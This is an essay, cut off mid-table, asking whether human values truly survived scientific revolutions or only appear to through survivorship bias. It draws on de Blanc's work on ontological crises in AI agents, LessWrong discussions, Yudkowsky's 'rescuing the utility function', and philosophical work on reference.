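# Did human values survive scientific revolutions, or do we only see the ones that did?

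## What is the claim that human values survived scientific revolutions?

Between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries, educated people changed their minds several times about what kind of world they lived in. Copernicus argued that the Earth was not at the centre of the universe, Darwin argued that humans descended from other animals, and quantum mechanics replaced the small solid particles that earlier physicists thought everything was made of. Throughout, people still loved their children, enjoyed their food and resented anyone who cheated them. A common argument draws a general conclusion about goals from this history. If human values survived these changes intact, then an agent can drastically revise its picture of the world and still care about the same things.

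That may well be right, but the examples are not a random sample. People looking for values that survived the Copernican revolution usually start from the values people hold now. They can easily overlook values that disappeared, and values that kept their names while the conduct they required changed. People once arranged their lives around the fate of the soul, the defence of honour, the avoidance of ritual pollution and the order of the heavens. It is much less obvious that those values survived than that parental love did.

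### Ontologies and ontological crises

An ontology here means the kinds of things a person, a culture or a machine takes the world to contain. A medieval Christian's ontology included angels and immortal souls. A modern chemist's includes electrons and, for many chemists, souls as well. Values often refer to things in an ontology. For example, someone who prays for the souls of the dead is praying for something that doesn't exist if there are no souls.

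Peter de Blanc (2011) named the resulting problem an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goals refer to things that its new picture of the world no longer contains. De Blanc was writing about artificial agents whose programmers give them a goal in the form of a utility function, a rule that assigns each possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. The list of possible states comes from the agent's ontology, which is its account of what the world contains. If the agent later finds a better ontology, the states on the old list may not appear on the new one, in which case the utility function can no longer be applied.

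His example is an agent that knows classical physics and is meant to keep some region of space at a certain temperature. The agent judges states by that region's temperature, which depends on how the atoms move, so its goal is ultimately about atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined or fundamental objects, and its new ontology may not include them at all. Learning more about the world has therefore left the agent unable to tell which states it wants.

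De Blanc proposed a procedure for translating the old goal into the new terms. He ended by noting that humans face ontological crises too and that someone should study how they cope. He also pointed out that a goal avoids the problem if it refers only to the agent's own sensory inputs, because the range of inputs the agent could receive stays the same whatever it comes to believe about atoms. He thought this was a poor way to build a machine, since its makers care about the world and not the machine's readings, but he observed that humans and other animals partly work like this. For example, a child can like sugar without knowing what it is, and will still like it after learning a theory of what it is.

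### The physics students

The claim that human values survived scientific revolutions appeared in its everyday form in a 2026 comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The thread was under *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay against one version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The standard example is a superhumanly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

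The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "orthogonality thesis", and people have since used it for claims of very different strength. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the modest claim that such a mind is possible in theory from the claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. The 2026 essay argues that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist in theory, but that realistic training and competition probably wouldn't produce one. One reason it gives is that a machine that keeps revising its physics would have to keep the idea of a paperclip coherent through every revision, which would be a handicap against rivals that didn't have to do this.

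Both defenders and critics of the thesis that intelligence and goals vary independently care whether human values survived. If goals usually survive a change of ontology, a machine could become far more intelligent and still pursue whatever odd goal it began with. If such changes usually disturb goals, the thesis is false.

One commenter was surprised that anyone found this hard. Humans keep their goals across ontologies "super easily", the commenter wrote: physics undergraduates don't usually change their taste in art or give up sex after an introductory course in quantum mechanics. (The commenter allowed that humans might have some special ingredient that neural networks lack.)

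Another reader answered that it depends on the change. Coming to believe in an all-powerful and perfectly good creator, or ceasing to, can greatly alter a person's goals, this reader said. The same reader guessed that discoveries about personal identity, such as whether "I" refers to some atoms or to a computation, would disturb goals more than the discovery that solid objects are forces interacting. A third reader complained that "forces interacting" badly understated quantum mechanics. On this reader's interpretation, physics now describes a branching tree of histories, each with its own weight, instead of a single history, and even the tree is not a basic part of the theory.

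If anything, the complaint supports the first commenter, because the students accepted a bigger revision than the usual summary suggests and their desires still didn't change. But it also distinguishes how much a discovery changes physics from how much it changes a person's life, which the exchange tended to conflate. Losing belief in God, for example, can change a person's life without changing any equation in physics.

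The essay's author had a different objection, that a college course does not make anyone orders of magnitude smarter. The first commenter thought this missed the point. In the essay's argument, greater intelligence changes an agent's ontology, which in turn changes its goals. The students test the second step. If their ontology changed and their goals did not, then a change of ontology is not enough to alter the goals of a vastly more intelligent mind, though something else might.

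This argument refutes the view that every change of ontology changes goals. But the reader who brought up God had claimed only that some do, and one case where goals survived doesn't refute that. The case is also an easy one. A liking for certain paintings and a desire for sex are close to the sensory end of human motivation, where de Blanc expected no crisis, and nothing in a course on quantum mechanics bears on either. A better test of whether values survive would look at people whose values referred to something the new theory removed.

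### The robot that collected coins

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, had put the question about humans more carefully in 2012. He imagined a robot whose job is to find and collect the spare change around its owner's house. In the robot's model of the world, the basic items are everyday objects, which obey something like high-school physics, and the people and pets obey some rudimentary psychology. The robot's goal is a utility function over this model, and it works well enough until a prankster "upgrades" the model to modern particle physics. The utility function is written for a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it returns an error when it receives something else, and the robot crashes even though the coins are still there.

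Dai thought that people have something in common with this robot. Their everyday models divide the world into Self, Other People and Dumb Matter. These models represent a person's pain as a kind of label attached to that person, and human values seem to need information in that form. Particle physics has no such labels, which raises the question of why physicists don't crash when they learn it.

His answer was that people keep their old model of the world and their old values, and add some rules of thumb for when to use a physics formula. A physicist who calculates with quantum states at work still thinks of their family as ordinary, macroscopic people. Dai called this "rather clever", because it means nobody has to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. He doubted that it would work in a future where people might have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds with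 no clear boundaries.

If he is right, the physics students are weaker evidence than they seem. Their values persisted because the part of their ontology that those values refer to hardly changed. They learned a theory and passed an exam in it, but they still made everyday choices, such as what to have for supper, using the same picture of the world as before.

There is a reason to expect this of physics in particular, which is that a new theory has to agree with the old one about ordinary events. Readers of LessWrong like to quote the novelist Greg Egan's line that it all adds up to normality. A ball dropped from 4.9 metres takes about a second to land, and a theory that put the figure at five seconds would be rejected. Any acceptable theory also has to leave room for coins, apples and other people in some form. Dai asked whether anyone should be so confident that things also add up to *moral*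 normality. A new theory doesn't have to leave room for a soul or a divine plan, because there is no measurement of a soul for it to reproduce.

One of Dai's readers drew much the same distinction, writing that discovering that something is not real is a far harder problem than discovering that it is not fundamental. Learning that apples consist of atoms shows only that they are not fundamental, and another reader reported having no difficulty eating them afterward. A believer who concludes that there is no God faces the harder problem, though the reader who drew the distinction added that people do manage it.

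### Does losing faith count?

Dai asked whether any humans had successfully come through an ontological crisis. The LessWrong wiki's entry on the term gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example, in which goals that came from a particular view of life become obsolete or even nonsensical and the person has to rebuild their preferences to fit the new view.

Dai was not persuaded. He wrote that an ontology of Gods, Self, Other People and Dumb Matter is not very different from one of Self, Other People and Dumb Matter, because the second is just the first with the number of gods set to zero. He thought this change was at most a mild crisis, if it was one at all, compared with the jump from everyday objects to microscopic particles.

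A reader gave an example in which that zero would matter a great deal. A believer might care so much about God's displeasure that the smallest difference in it outweighs any amount of other good or bad. Worldly considerations would then decide almost nothing for this person, but would decide everything if the person stopped believing in God. Dai replied that he doubted anyone has such a ranking, since religious people often break what they take to be God's commands. He thought it more likely that God's pleasure is one consideration among many, and that people who stop believing fall back on what they were already doing.

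The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Dai counts how many categories vanish from the ontology, and by that count losing God is a small change. The wiki entry considers how much of a person's conduct depended on the category, which might be nearly all of it for a monk who rises at two in the morning to pray. The second measure is surely the relevant one for whether values survive. Dai's reply about ordinary believers could still be correct, but it is a conjecture about what people do after they lose their faith, and neither he nor his critic gave evidence about this.

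Another reader wanted to know what "successfully" meant. Many people's moral views seem to depend on a free will that stands outside physics. Faced with evidence that humans are physical systems, some deny that we are, others revise their idea of free will to fit, and others give up on free will. The reader thought that people call whichever response matches their own thinking successful, and that one camp eventually wins the argument for mostly sociological reasons. If so, later generations will hear about the crisis from the winners, who have a motive to describe the outcome as survival.

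### The argument and its weak premise

Set out in steps, the argument from history runs as follows.

1. Human ontologies have changed radically, through Copernicus, Darwin, quantum mechanics and other revolutions.
2. Human values persisted through those changes.
3. So agents can generally carry their values across radical changes of ontology.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute as a statement about science, but Dai's account of the physicists raises a doubt about whether the ontologies people live by changed as much as the ones in their textbooks. The step from premise 2 to the conclusion also needs care because of the word "generally". A single value that survived a real crisis would show that survival is possible, but showing that it is usual requires knowing what share of the values at risk survived.

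The second premise is the one under test. It could mean that some human values persisted, which is plainly true, or that most of the values a revolution put at risk persisted. The conclusion needs the stronger reading, but the examples people give tend to support only the weaker one. The examples are also selected: the blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that people who describe such crises typically choose cases where it is fairly obvious how a human would want things to turn out. In the coin robot example, it is clear that the robot should still pursue the coins.

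Premise 2 may suffer from what statisticians call survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed a filter. The standard illustration dates from 1943, when the mathematician Abraham Wald was studying damage to American bombers for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. As the story usually goes, the bombers that came home had most of their holes in the fuselage and few around the engines. The officers wanted to add armour to the fuselage, but Wald told them to armour the engines instead. Enemy fire presumably hit all parts of the planes, so finding few holes around the engines meant that planes hit there had not come back.

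Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the dramatic parts of the story. Wald's surviving memoranda are highly technical and give the military no advice about armour. But the reasoning does seem to be his. W. Allen Wallis, who wrote a memoir of the group, later recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald had worked out how vulnerable each part was by assuming that hits fell evenly over the planes.

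A worked example that Casselman takes from this material shows how much the missing planes matter. Of 400 bombers that set out, 380 return. Among those, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. An inspector who walks around the airfield sees 60 damaged planes, and every one of them flew home, so as far as the inspector can tell a bomber can take five hits and be fine. Now bring in the 20 that are missing, and suppose that enemy fire brought all of them down. That makes 80 planes with at least one hit. Suppose also, as a first approximation, that a plane has the same chance *q* of surviving each hit. Dividing each group of damaged survivors by its chance of surviving that many hits should then give back the 80:

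32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

The solution is a *q* of about 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15 per cent chance of bringing the plane down. About 12 of the 20 lost bombers would have fallen to the first hit, though inspecting the planes on the airfield would show neither figure.

Someone who surveys present-day values and finds that many are older than Copernicus is in the inspector's position. The survey would look much the same whether nine tenths of the values at risk had died or none had, so the possibility of bias does not show that premise 2 is false.

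Wald could correct for the missing planes because he knew how many had taken off and assumed that enemy fire accounted for all the losses. Correcting for lost values is harder, because no one kept a list of what people cared about in 1500, and a value can disappear because of conquest, new laws or rising wealth rather than science. A more basic difficulty is that people can disagree about whether a value survived, even with all the historical evidence in front of them, whereas it was clear whether a bomber had returned.

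## What counts as a value surviving?

Comparing what a value required people to do before and after a change of ontology is a better way to tell whether it survived than looking at whether its name did. A word can stay in use for centuries while the conduct associated with it changes completely, and people sometimes drop a word but carry on much as before.

### Four outcomes

Suppose the people of a village believe that God punishes anyone who lies under oath, whether or not a court finds out. They treat a sworn oath as sacred. Their grandchildren stop believing in God.

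The sanctity of oaths is an exposed value in this village, meaning that its object or its justification depended on a part of the ontology that people later revised. The villagers also hate being lied to, but that value was never exposed, because people can resent a liar whether or not they believe in God. Its outcome is "untouched". An untouched value is not evidence that values can survive an ontological crisis, because it never went through one.

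The sanctity of oaths could meet any of three fates:

- The grandchildren might still refuse to lie under oath, even where nobody could ever catch them, and explain this by what they owe their neighbours. The value then counts as reinterpreted, because it still asks for largely the same conduct under a new account of its object.
- They might keep the ceremony and go on calling oaths sacred, but see nothing wrong with a lie that is safe from prosecution. The value then counts as replaced. It has kept its name and its place in the courtroom, but what it asks for has changed.
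- They might treat a sworn statement like any other statement, with nothing else doing the oath's old job. The value then counts as abandoned, because it no longer guides conduct under any name.

In most trials, reinterpretation and replacement would look the same. A witness who reveres the oath and a witness who fears prison both tell the truth when a lie might be discovered. We can tell reinterpretation from replacement by looking at what people now do in a situation where the old and new accounts could recommend different conduct. In the village, that situation is a lie no court could detect. Asking the grandchildren whether they still hold oaths sacred wouldn't settle it, because relabelling (a change of name or justification) can hide either reinterpretation or replacement.

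The test should compare what each generation feels guilty about and condemns in others, as well as what it does, because the grandparents presumably told some lies under oath too. People can also stop doing something for lack of opportunity. If the village closes its court, nobody will swear oaths there, but the villagers might still think oaths are binding. People can also disagree about what counts as "largely the same conduct", but if the old and new accounts differ only about one rare kind of oath, it would be pedantic to say that the value had been replaced.

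### Heat turns out to consist of moving particles

Some changes of ontology pass this test easily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, describes one in *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. He imagines that people value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm, in the same way that most people want their friends to be happy and not just seem happy. Scientists then discover that heat is disordered kinetic energy, the random motion of particles. When people picture particles bumping into each other, the picture doesn't feel warm.

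People who value warm baths and then learn that the water is made of moving particles could despair, concluding that the universe contains no heat. Or they could conclude that the moving particles are heat, that the bath is as warm as ever, and that they should go on valuing warm baths. Because their feelings don't adjust to the new picture automatically, they might also practice imagining warmth whenever they imagine fast particles. Yudkowsky calls the second response "rescuing the utility function". His rule is that when one thing turns out to consist of another, people should by default feel about the second as they felt about the first.

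Yudkowsky argues that human emotions attach to a built-in picture of the world, and that nobody had reason to expect physics to match that picture at the lowest level. In his view, someone who says "there is really no such thing as heat" is recommending that we care about heat only if it is basic to physics, even though the statement sounds like a report of a discovery. The discovery doesn't force anyone to accept the recommendation.

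Consistency doesn't force anyone to rescue a value or to abandon it. Yudkowsky compares an agent that has erased all its feelings about warmth with an agent that values the motion of particles. Both are consistent, and neither wants to become the other. A confused person somewhere in between can't use consistency to choose, since both options offer it. The case for rescuing the value rests on this person's sense that ending up caring about nothing would be a strange way to resolve the confusion.

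If both responses are consistent, which one people gave is a question for historians. The article presents the principle as a statement of what people should do and disclaims any theory of what they actually do, so it is a mistake to cite the principle as evidence that values survived.

Heat passes the conduct test because the old and new accounts never disagree about which rooms are warm, so a person who used to light the fire on winter mornings has no reason to do anything differently. But Arbital describes a possible complication, in which people had grouped the heat of chilli peppers with the heat of a fireplace and valued both as "warmth". Once they learn that the two are physically different, they have to decide whether a hot curry is still good for a cold guest in the same way as a fire.

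### Souls turn out not to exist

The comparison with heat helps less when the thing people valued turns out not to exist, which one of Wei Dai's readers called the harder problem. Heat is real and consists of moving particles, but if souls don't exist, they don't consist of anything.

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Tegmark imagines programmers telling an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. The AI first tries to make people more compassionate and get more of them into church. Later it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that souls don't exist. Tegmark asks what the AI does next, but doesn't answer. He thinks other goals, such as making human life as meaningful as possible, could fail in the same way.

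Yudkowsky's article discusses what people could do when the theory behind one of their values is discredited. Physicists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose someone explicitly believed that caloric was what made warm things good. After caloric is discredited, this person could give up on warmth, or could value the nearest thing to caloric instead. Yudkowsky suggests electricity, which seems a silly thing to value for that reason. The person could also drop the theory and keep the feelings about warmth that came before it. He treats a believer in divine command, the view that goodness is whatever God wants, in the same way. After losing God, this person could despair, obey the closest available substitute, or return to the feelings that made the theory attractive and work out how to act on them in a world without God. Yudkowsky expects most confused people to prefer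 returning to their earlier feelings, because the theory rested on a factual mistake and would need a lot of stretching to fit the new facts.

When people go back to their feelings to decide what to value, it isn't obvious whether their old values have survived. Suppose a believer tells the truth, gives to the poor and keeps the Sabbath, all because God wants it. After losing their faith and going back to their feelings, they still tell the truth and give to the poor, but they work on the Sabbath because God's will was their only reason to rest. Honesty and charity count as reinterpreted, while Sabbath observance counts as abandoned unless the person still keeps a day of rest for some other reason. "Obeying God" therefore has no single outcome, and it is better to score each of the values it supported separately.

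Tegmark's AI may be worse off than the believer, because it has only the goal its programmers wrote, with no earlier feelings behind it. Once it learns that souls don't exist, the programmers could tell it that they had really wanted compassion, and that it can now ignore church attendance, which was a means to heaven. But this correction would come from the programmers' feelings, and nothing in the goal as written favours compassion over church attendance.

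### The corridor that was longer than expected

De Blanc's procedure for translating an old goal into a new ontology is useful here because it quantifies how much of the old description is preserved. He builds a map, φ, from each state in the new ontology to a state in the old one, or to several old states with a probability for each. If *U* is the old utility function, the translated one is *U* ∘ φ, so the agent judges a new state by how it valued the corresponding old state or states.

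The difficulty is choosing the map from new states to old ones. De Blanc looks for it together with a second map, from old states to new ones. The agent should be able to predict the result of an action in the new model by translating its situation into the old model, taking the action there, and translating the result back. The same should work in the opposite direction, and the two models should predict the same sensor readings. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch. The procedure ignores the states' names, so relabelling them can't affect the result.

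De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It discovers that the corridor really has five places. He thinks the natural answer is that it should still go to the right end, though with some strain one could argue for stopping one step short.

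He ran a search that starts from a random map and makes small improvements until it can find no more. Different runs produced different maps, and the best of ten is shown below. The last column gives the probability that a place in the new corridor, mapped to the old model and back, returns to itself.

| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor | Chance of coming back as itself |
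|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.715 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0.276 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.715 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The translated goal assigns 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, so the agent walks to the right end as before. The round trip recovers both ends almost perfectly, but the middle place comes back as itself only 27.6% of the time, less often than if one of the three inner places were picked at random. A round trip that starts in the old corridor loses less. The old corridor's two inner places come back as themselves about 85% of the time.

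The ends translate well because the agent can see when it has reached one. The inner places look alike to the agent, which can tell them apart only by how many steps they are from an end. The original goal was therefore easy to translate. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four places, the same map would have given a value of 1 to the fourth place in the new corridor and about 0.5 to the middle, so an agent following it would go to the fourth place. That place is still one step from the right end, but it is three steps from the left end instead of two. The goal has survived if its point was to stay near the right-hand door, but not if its point was to stay two steps from the left-hand door, and nothing in either model shows which of these mattered.

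Survival can be a matter of degree, and the same discovery can leave one goal intact while it blurs another. But de Blanc's numbers measure how much of a description the agent can recover, and a person might lose interest in a goal even if it translates perfectly. He called the method ad hoc, and it works only for small models with a finite list of states.

De Blanc's procedure also can't handle a goal whose object matches nothing in the new ontology. The probabilities for each new state have to add up to one, so every new state must correspond to something in the old ontology, however poor the match. Tegmark's AI, for example, has an old model in which souls reach heaven and a new model in which nothing does. If the procedure treated some new states as partial matches for heaven, the AI would pursue those. If it matched none of them to heaven, every state would have the same value and the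 AI would have no reason to prefer any of them. Both results are valid utility functions, and neither indicates that the goal has lost its object. The total mismatch would presumably be large, but de Blanc doesn't propose a level at which the agent should give up. He expected old and new ontologies to resemble each other because both model the same reality, which is reasonable for corridors and atoms but may not hold for heaven.

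### When does something still deserve the old name?

Philosophers have spent decades on where to draw that line, usually by asking about words. When a theory turns out to be badly wrong, should people say the things it described don't exist, or that they exist and the theory was mistaken about them?

The American philosopher David Lewis held that a theoretical term refers to whatever fits the important claims of the theory it comes from, even if the fit is imperfect. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he applied this to value. He thought that perhaps nothing strictly counts as a value, because genuine values would have to meet an impossible condition, but that something that qualifies imperfectly can still be called a value in a looser sense. He regarded the choice between the strict and loose senses as mainly a matter of temperament.

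Richard Joyce argued in *The Myth of Morality* (2001) that some parts of a concept are not negotiable. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that was supposed to escape from things as they burned. We can't say that phlogiston turned out to be oxygen, because escaping was essential to the concept and oxygen doesn't escape from burning things. Joyce thought that moral concepts also have an essential part, the claim that people have reasons to act morally regardless of what they want. He believed that there are no such reasons, and that what remains without this claim is too damaged to count as morality.

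Lewis and Joyce might agree on every fact about what the world contains and still disagree about whether value survived. The history of science doesn't settle the question either, since scientists have sometimes revised a mistaken concept and sometimes rejected it. *Free will eliminativism* (Caruso, 2015) reports the philosopher Shaun Nichols's observation that people once thought whales were fish, and that when this proved wrong, taxonomists kept the word "whale" and reclassified whales as mammals. The concepts of witches and phlogiston also involved serious errors, but people concluded that neither existed.

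Two theories of reference, which explain how a word gets attached to a thing, lead to these different verdicts. On a descriptive theory, a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it, so if nothing fits, the thing doesn't exist. On a causal-historical theory, someone first attaches the word to a thing and later speakers inherit the connection, so they can be very wrong about the thing and still be talking about it. In 1983, Stephen Stich used a descriptive theory to argue that beliefs don't exist, because the everyday psychology that gives the word "belief" its meaning is deeply mistaken. William Lycan replied, as Caruso recounts, that he was willing to give up large parts of that psychology and conclude only that people had been wrong about beliefs.

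Stich later turned against his own argument. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) he wrote that it had depended on a theory of reference, and he came to doubt that there is always a fact that determines whether the old things exist. Sometimes the outcome may depend on the scientists' personalities and politics. Mallon, Machery and colleagues, including Stich, coined "arguments from reference" for reasoning that draws a substantial conclusion from an assumed theory of reference, and they challenged it with evidence about how ordinary people use words.

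Some of that evidence suggests that people use both theories. In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016) used experiments to argue that words for natural kinds, such as "water" or "tiger", sometimes refer descriptively and sometimes causally, depending on the conversation. If they are right, someone who says "free will doesn't exist" and someone who says "free will isn't what we thought" could both be saying something true.

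Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, adapted one of these experiments. Participants read about the catoblepas, a bull-like animal in medieval natural history with scales, poisonous breath and a head too heavy to lift. No such animal ever lived. In the story, historians have discovered that the reports came from people who saw wildebeest and misdescribed them. Devitt and Porter first asked an open question about what textbooks should say. Of the 53 answers they could classify, 30 treated the catoblepas as real and 23 as nonexistent. One answer, which they had to set aside, was "They were actually wildebeasts so there is no such thing as Catoblepas."

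They then asked new participants to judge statements true or false. Of the 38 who read that catoblepas were real animals that had been falsely described, 34 called the statement true. Of the 40 who read that catoblepas did not really exist, 33 called that statement true. When another 62 people judged both statements in turn, half contradicted themselves, nearly always by agreeing with both.

Devitt and Porter don't think this shows the word has two meanings. The participants who explained their contradictory answers gave no sign of noticing an ambiguity. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, only 17 per cent of answers were "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no". Devitt and Porter suspect the tests are faulty because they ask people about unfamiliar words in fantastical stories. They attribute the contradictions to people not having mastered the word. That criticism applies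 less to "honour" or "sacred", which people have used all their lives, so the results may not carry over to those words.

Still, the experiment suggests that whether a value seems to have survived can depend on how the question is worded. A historian who asks whether honour still exists in a changed form may well get a yes, and so may one who asks whether honour has died out. The conduct test avoids some of this trouble because it doesn't depend on the word. For example, someone's religion might permit fish on fast days but forbid meat. The word "whale" stayed in use after biologists reclassified whales as mammals, but that doesn't tell us whether this person still eats whale on fast days.

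The generous, causal way of speaking may also work better for some objects than for others. Caruso points out that it is easy to imagine how "whale" got attached to whales, because somebody could point at one, but nobody could point at free will. He thinks the term probably got attached to the feeling of acting freely, and since he believes this feeling misleads us, he concludes that we should give up the idea of free will whichever theory we use. Souls seem to be in a similar position. A person can point to a breathing body or describe an inner experience, but anyone who says that this is what "soul" meant all along has to explain how that fits with the belief that souls go to heaven.

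### The problem of grain

The conduct test still needs a description of the value, and the choice of description can decide the result. Honour can't disappear while people live in groups if it is described as caring about one's standing in the eyes of others, but it has disappeared if it is described as answering an insult with a challenge to a duel. Both descriptions are accurate, and more evidence about duels wouldn't show which to use. This is the problem of grain, meaning how finely to describe a value before asking what happened to it.

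How finely we divide values can change the survival rate even when the facts stay the same. Suppose honour in some society consisted of ten obligations, and eight of them have disappeared. The survival rate is 100 per cent if we count honour as one broad value that survived, but 20 per cent if we count each obligation separately.

The conduct test doesn't work if a value is described too broadly. Someone who cares about their standing might respond to an insult by fighting, suing, writing to a newspaper or laughing it off. If nearly anything a person does is compatible with the value, the old and new accounts can't recommend different conduct, and the value passes without having been tested. If the description is too narrow, a value counts as lost too easily. If honour meant fighting with swords, we would have to say, absurdly, that it disappeared when gentlemen took up pistols.

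A reasonable compromise is to describe the value as people would have described it before the revision, at the level where they would have blamed someone for falling short. Honour, for example, might be described as requiring a gentleman to risk his life rather than leave a serious insult unanswered. That description covers both swords and pistols, and a man could clearly fail to live up to it. This approach leaves some discretion, since a duellist, his wife and his priest might have given different accounts of what honour required. But it stops a later historian from choosing the description after seeing which one gives the preferred answer.

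Yudkowsky's advice to go back to earlier feelings runs into the same problem, because it is unclear how far back a person should go. He imagines Alice, who believes in private property and then learns that everything is made of atoms, including her own body, which constantly exchanges gases with the air. She could give up on ownership, or start again from her feelings about deserving and owning. But she might prefer to keep her whole theory and apply it to collections of atoms, because, unlike divine command, it never rested on a false belief about the world. Yudkowsky leaves open which explicit theories deserve rescuing. One reason not to rescue them is that people are bad at constructing moral theories, and most existing ones are incoherent or evil.

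On the other side, he notes that much of what people value most is explicit theory. Babies aren't born believing that all sapient beings should have rights. People may have come to believe this partly because they thought God created all souls equal, and according to Arbital, Christian theology played an important part in the growth of opposition to slavery. If we count only inborn feelings as values, almost everything survived, because a new theory of the world doesn't remove an inborn feeling. But that would leave out opposition to slavery, surely one of the values whose survival people most want to know about.

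The standard examples of surviving values tend to be broad, such as loving one's children or enjoying food. Comparing them with a narrow description of honour would make family feeling look more durable than it may be. A fair comparison would describe parental love just as narrowly, by listing what parents in 1500 thought they owed their children and checking how much of it parents still accept. Some of those duties would have been vulnerable to scientific change, such as any duty to get a newborn baptised quickly for the sake of its soul.

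## How could selection make survival look more common than it was?

Wald could attribute all the missing bombers to enemy fire, but a lost value can be missing from a count for several reasons, some of which depend more on the person counting than on the surviving evidence.

### How lost values drop out of the count

The simplest mistake is to list only the values people still hold. Someone who asks whether honesty, friendship and love of children survived Copernicus will find that they did, but probably wouldn't think to ask about a value that had died out. *Basic Human Values*, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, identifies ten kinds of value that people in all cultures recognise, such as security, achievement and benevolence. An earlier version of the list had an eleventh kind, spiritual values, which researchers dropped because its meaning varied too much between cultures. The list did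 draw partly on the major religions, and dropping spiritual values made sense for comparing living societies. But the omission makes the list a poor guide to how scientific revolutions affect values, since spiritual values are probably the ones they affect most.

Values that have been replaced often seem to have survived because people still use the old word, as with the village grandchildren who went on calling oaths sacred. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought something like this had happened to "ought". In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she argued that the word got its special moral sense from the belief that God lays down laws. People then gave up this belief (she thought Protestants had largely done so by the Reformation) but went on saying "ought" with the same solemn emphasis. She compared this to a society that still calls people criminals after it has abolished and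 forgotten criminal law. Alasdair MacIntyre later made a similar comparison in *After Virtue*, which IAI's *Alasdair MacIntyre* recounts. He imagined a society that has lost its scientific knowledge in a disaster but still talks about atoms and experiments.

If Anscombe is right, finding "you ought to keep your promises" in both a medieval sermon and a modern newspaper doesn't establish whether a value survived or was lost. Her argument is about whether "ought" still has a meaning, and people who use it without one might keep their promises as faithfully as before. The conduct test would then count promise-keeping as reinterpreted. Her clearest example of a word changing its content is the Greek *hamartanein*, which once meant to make a mistake or miss the mark and came to mean to sin under Christianity. Critics have replied that she gives no good reason to stop talking about moral obligation.

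People also tend to reclassify abandoned values as superstition or error, so these values never reach the list. For example, a modern writer would probably put a household's sense that it owed some of its milk to the fairies in a book about folklore, not one about ethics. The best-known history of such beliefs in England is Keith Thomas's *Religion and the Decline of Magic* (1971), which covers witchcraft, astrology, ghosts, fairies and omens. *A Work Out of Time* (Machielsen and Pfeffer, 2023) quotes Thomas's remark that these beliefs are now "rightly disdained by intelligent persons". Thomas added that equally intelligent people had once taken them seriously, and he wanted to explain why. A reader who remembers only the disdain will treat the values that rested on these beliefs as mistakes too.

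Every exposed value that people abandoned rested on something they no longer believe, so we can always call it a false belief instead of a lost value. This filter therefore removes the cases that count against the claim that values survived.

Sometimes the reclassification is correct. Thomas found a letter from Richard Overton, a seventeenth-century radical notorious for attacking superstition, asking the astrologer William Lilly for career advice. Overton presumably wanted a good career and consulted the stars as a means to it. When people like him stopped trusting astrologers, they lost a method but kept the goal. Leaving milk for the fairies could also have been a method if the household only wanted to avoid bad luck, but it was a value of its own if they thought of the milk as a debt.

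Other values are missing because the records of them are lost or nobody reads them. For example, a labourer who couldn't write might have told only his children what he thought he owed the dead. In *The Making of the English Working Class*, E. P. Thompson (1963) complained that scholars searched the Industrial Revolution for forerunners of the welfare state and other later successes, and forgot the people whose hopes didn't anticipate what came next. He wanted to rescue those people, including hand-loom weavers and the followers of the prophet Joanna Southcott, from "the enormous condescension of posterity". Susan Mumm has described how historians also study surviving charities more than closed ones, because the survivors are more likely to have usable records.

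Most of the people Thompson had in mind lost to factories and governments, not to a scientific discovery, so few of their values count as exposed to a scientific revolution. But historians could, for the same reasons, overlook a value that people abandoned along with an old model of the heavens. Thompson also pointed out that causes lost in England might still be won in Asia or Africa, so a value abandoned in one country can survive elsewhere.

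Nobody can give an example of a value that left no trace, so it is hard to say how much this filter matters. The astronomer Avi Loeb faces the same difficulty with scientific discoveries in Scientific American's *The Empty Half of the Glass May Also Be Full*. Biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's rules of heredity for about three decades before others rediscovered them, and people tell such stories to show that the truth eventually prevails. Loeb replies that there must have been many good ideas that nobody ever recognised. He is probably right, but he can't say how many there were.

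People may also decide afterwards that whatever lasted was the core. If a church gives up its fasts and keeps its almsgiving, its members can say that charity was the point all along. This reasoning makes it true by definition that core values survive. One could check whether people considered the same values central before they had to give any up, for example by looking up whether a bishop in 1500 would have agreed that alms mattered more than fasts.

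Counting values that a scientific revolution never challenged as survivors is a separate error, which someone could make even with a complete list of everything people cared about in 1500. A doctor would similarly overstate the recovery rate for cholera by including people who never caught it. The physics students' taste in art doesn't count as a survivor because physics never challenged it.

### An invented example with 100 values

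An invented example shows how these errors can combine. Suppose a society held 100 values before a scientific revolution, and an observer today tries to work out how many survived. The observer notices most of the values that still guide people, fewer of the replaced ones, and few of the abandoned ones.

| Outcome | Number of values | Share the observer notices | Number noticed |
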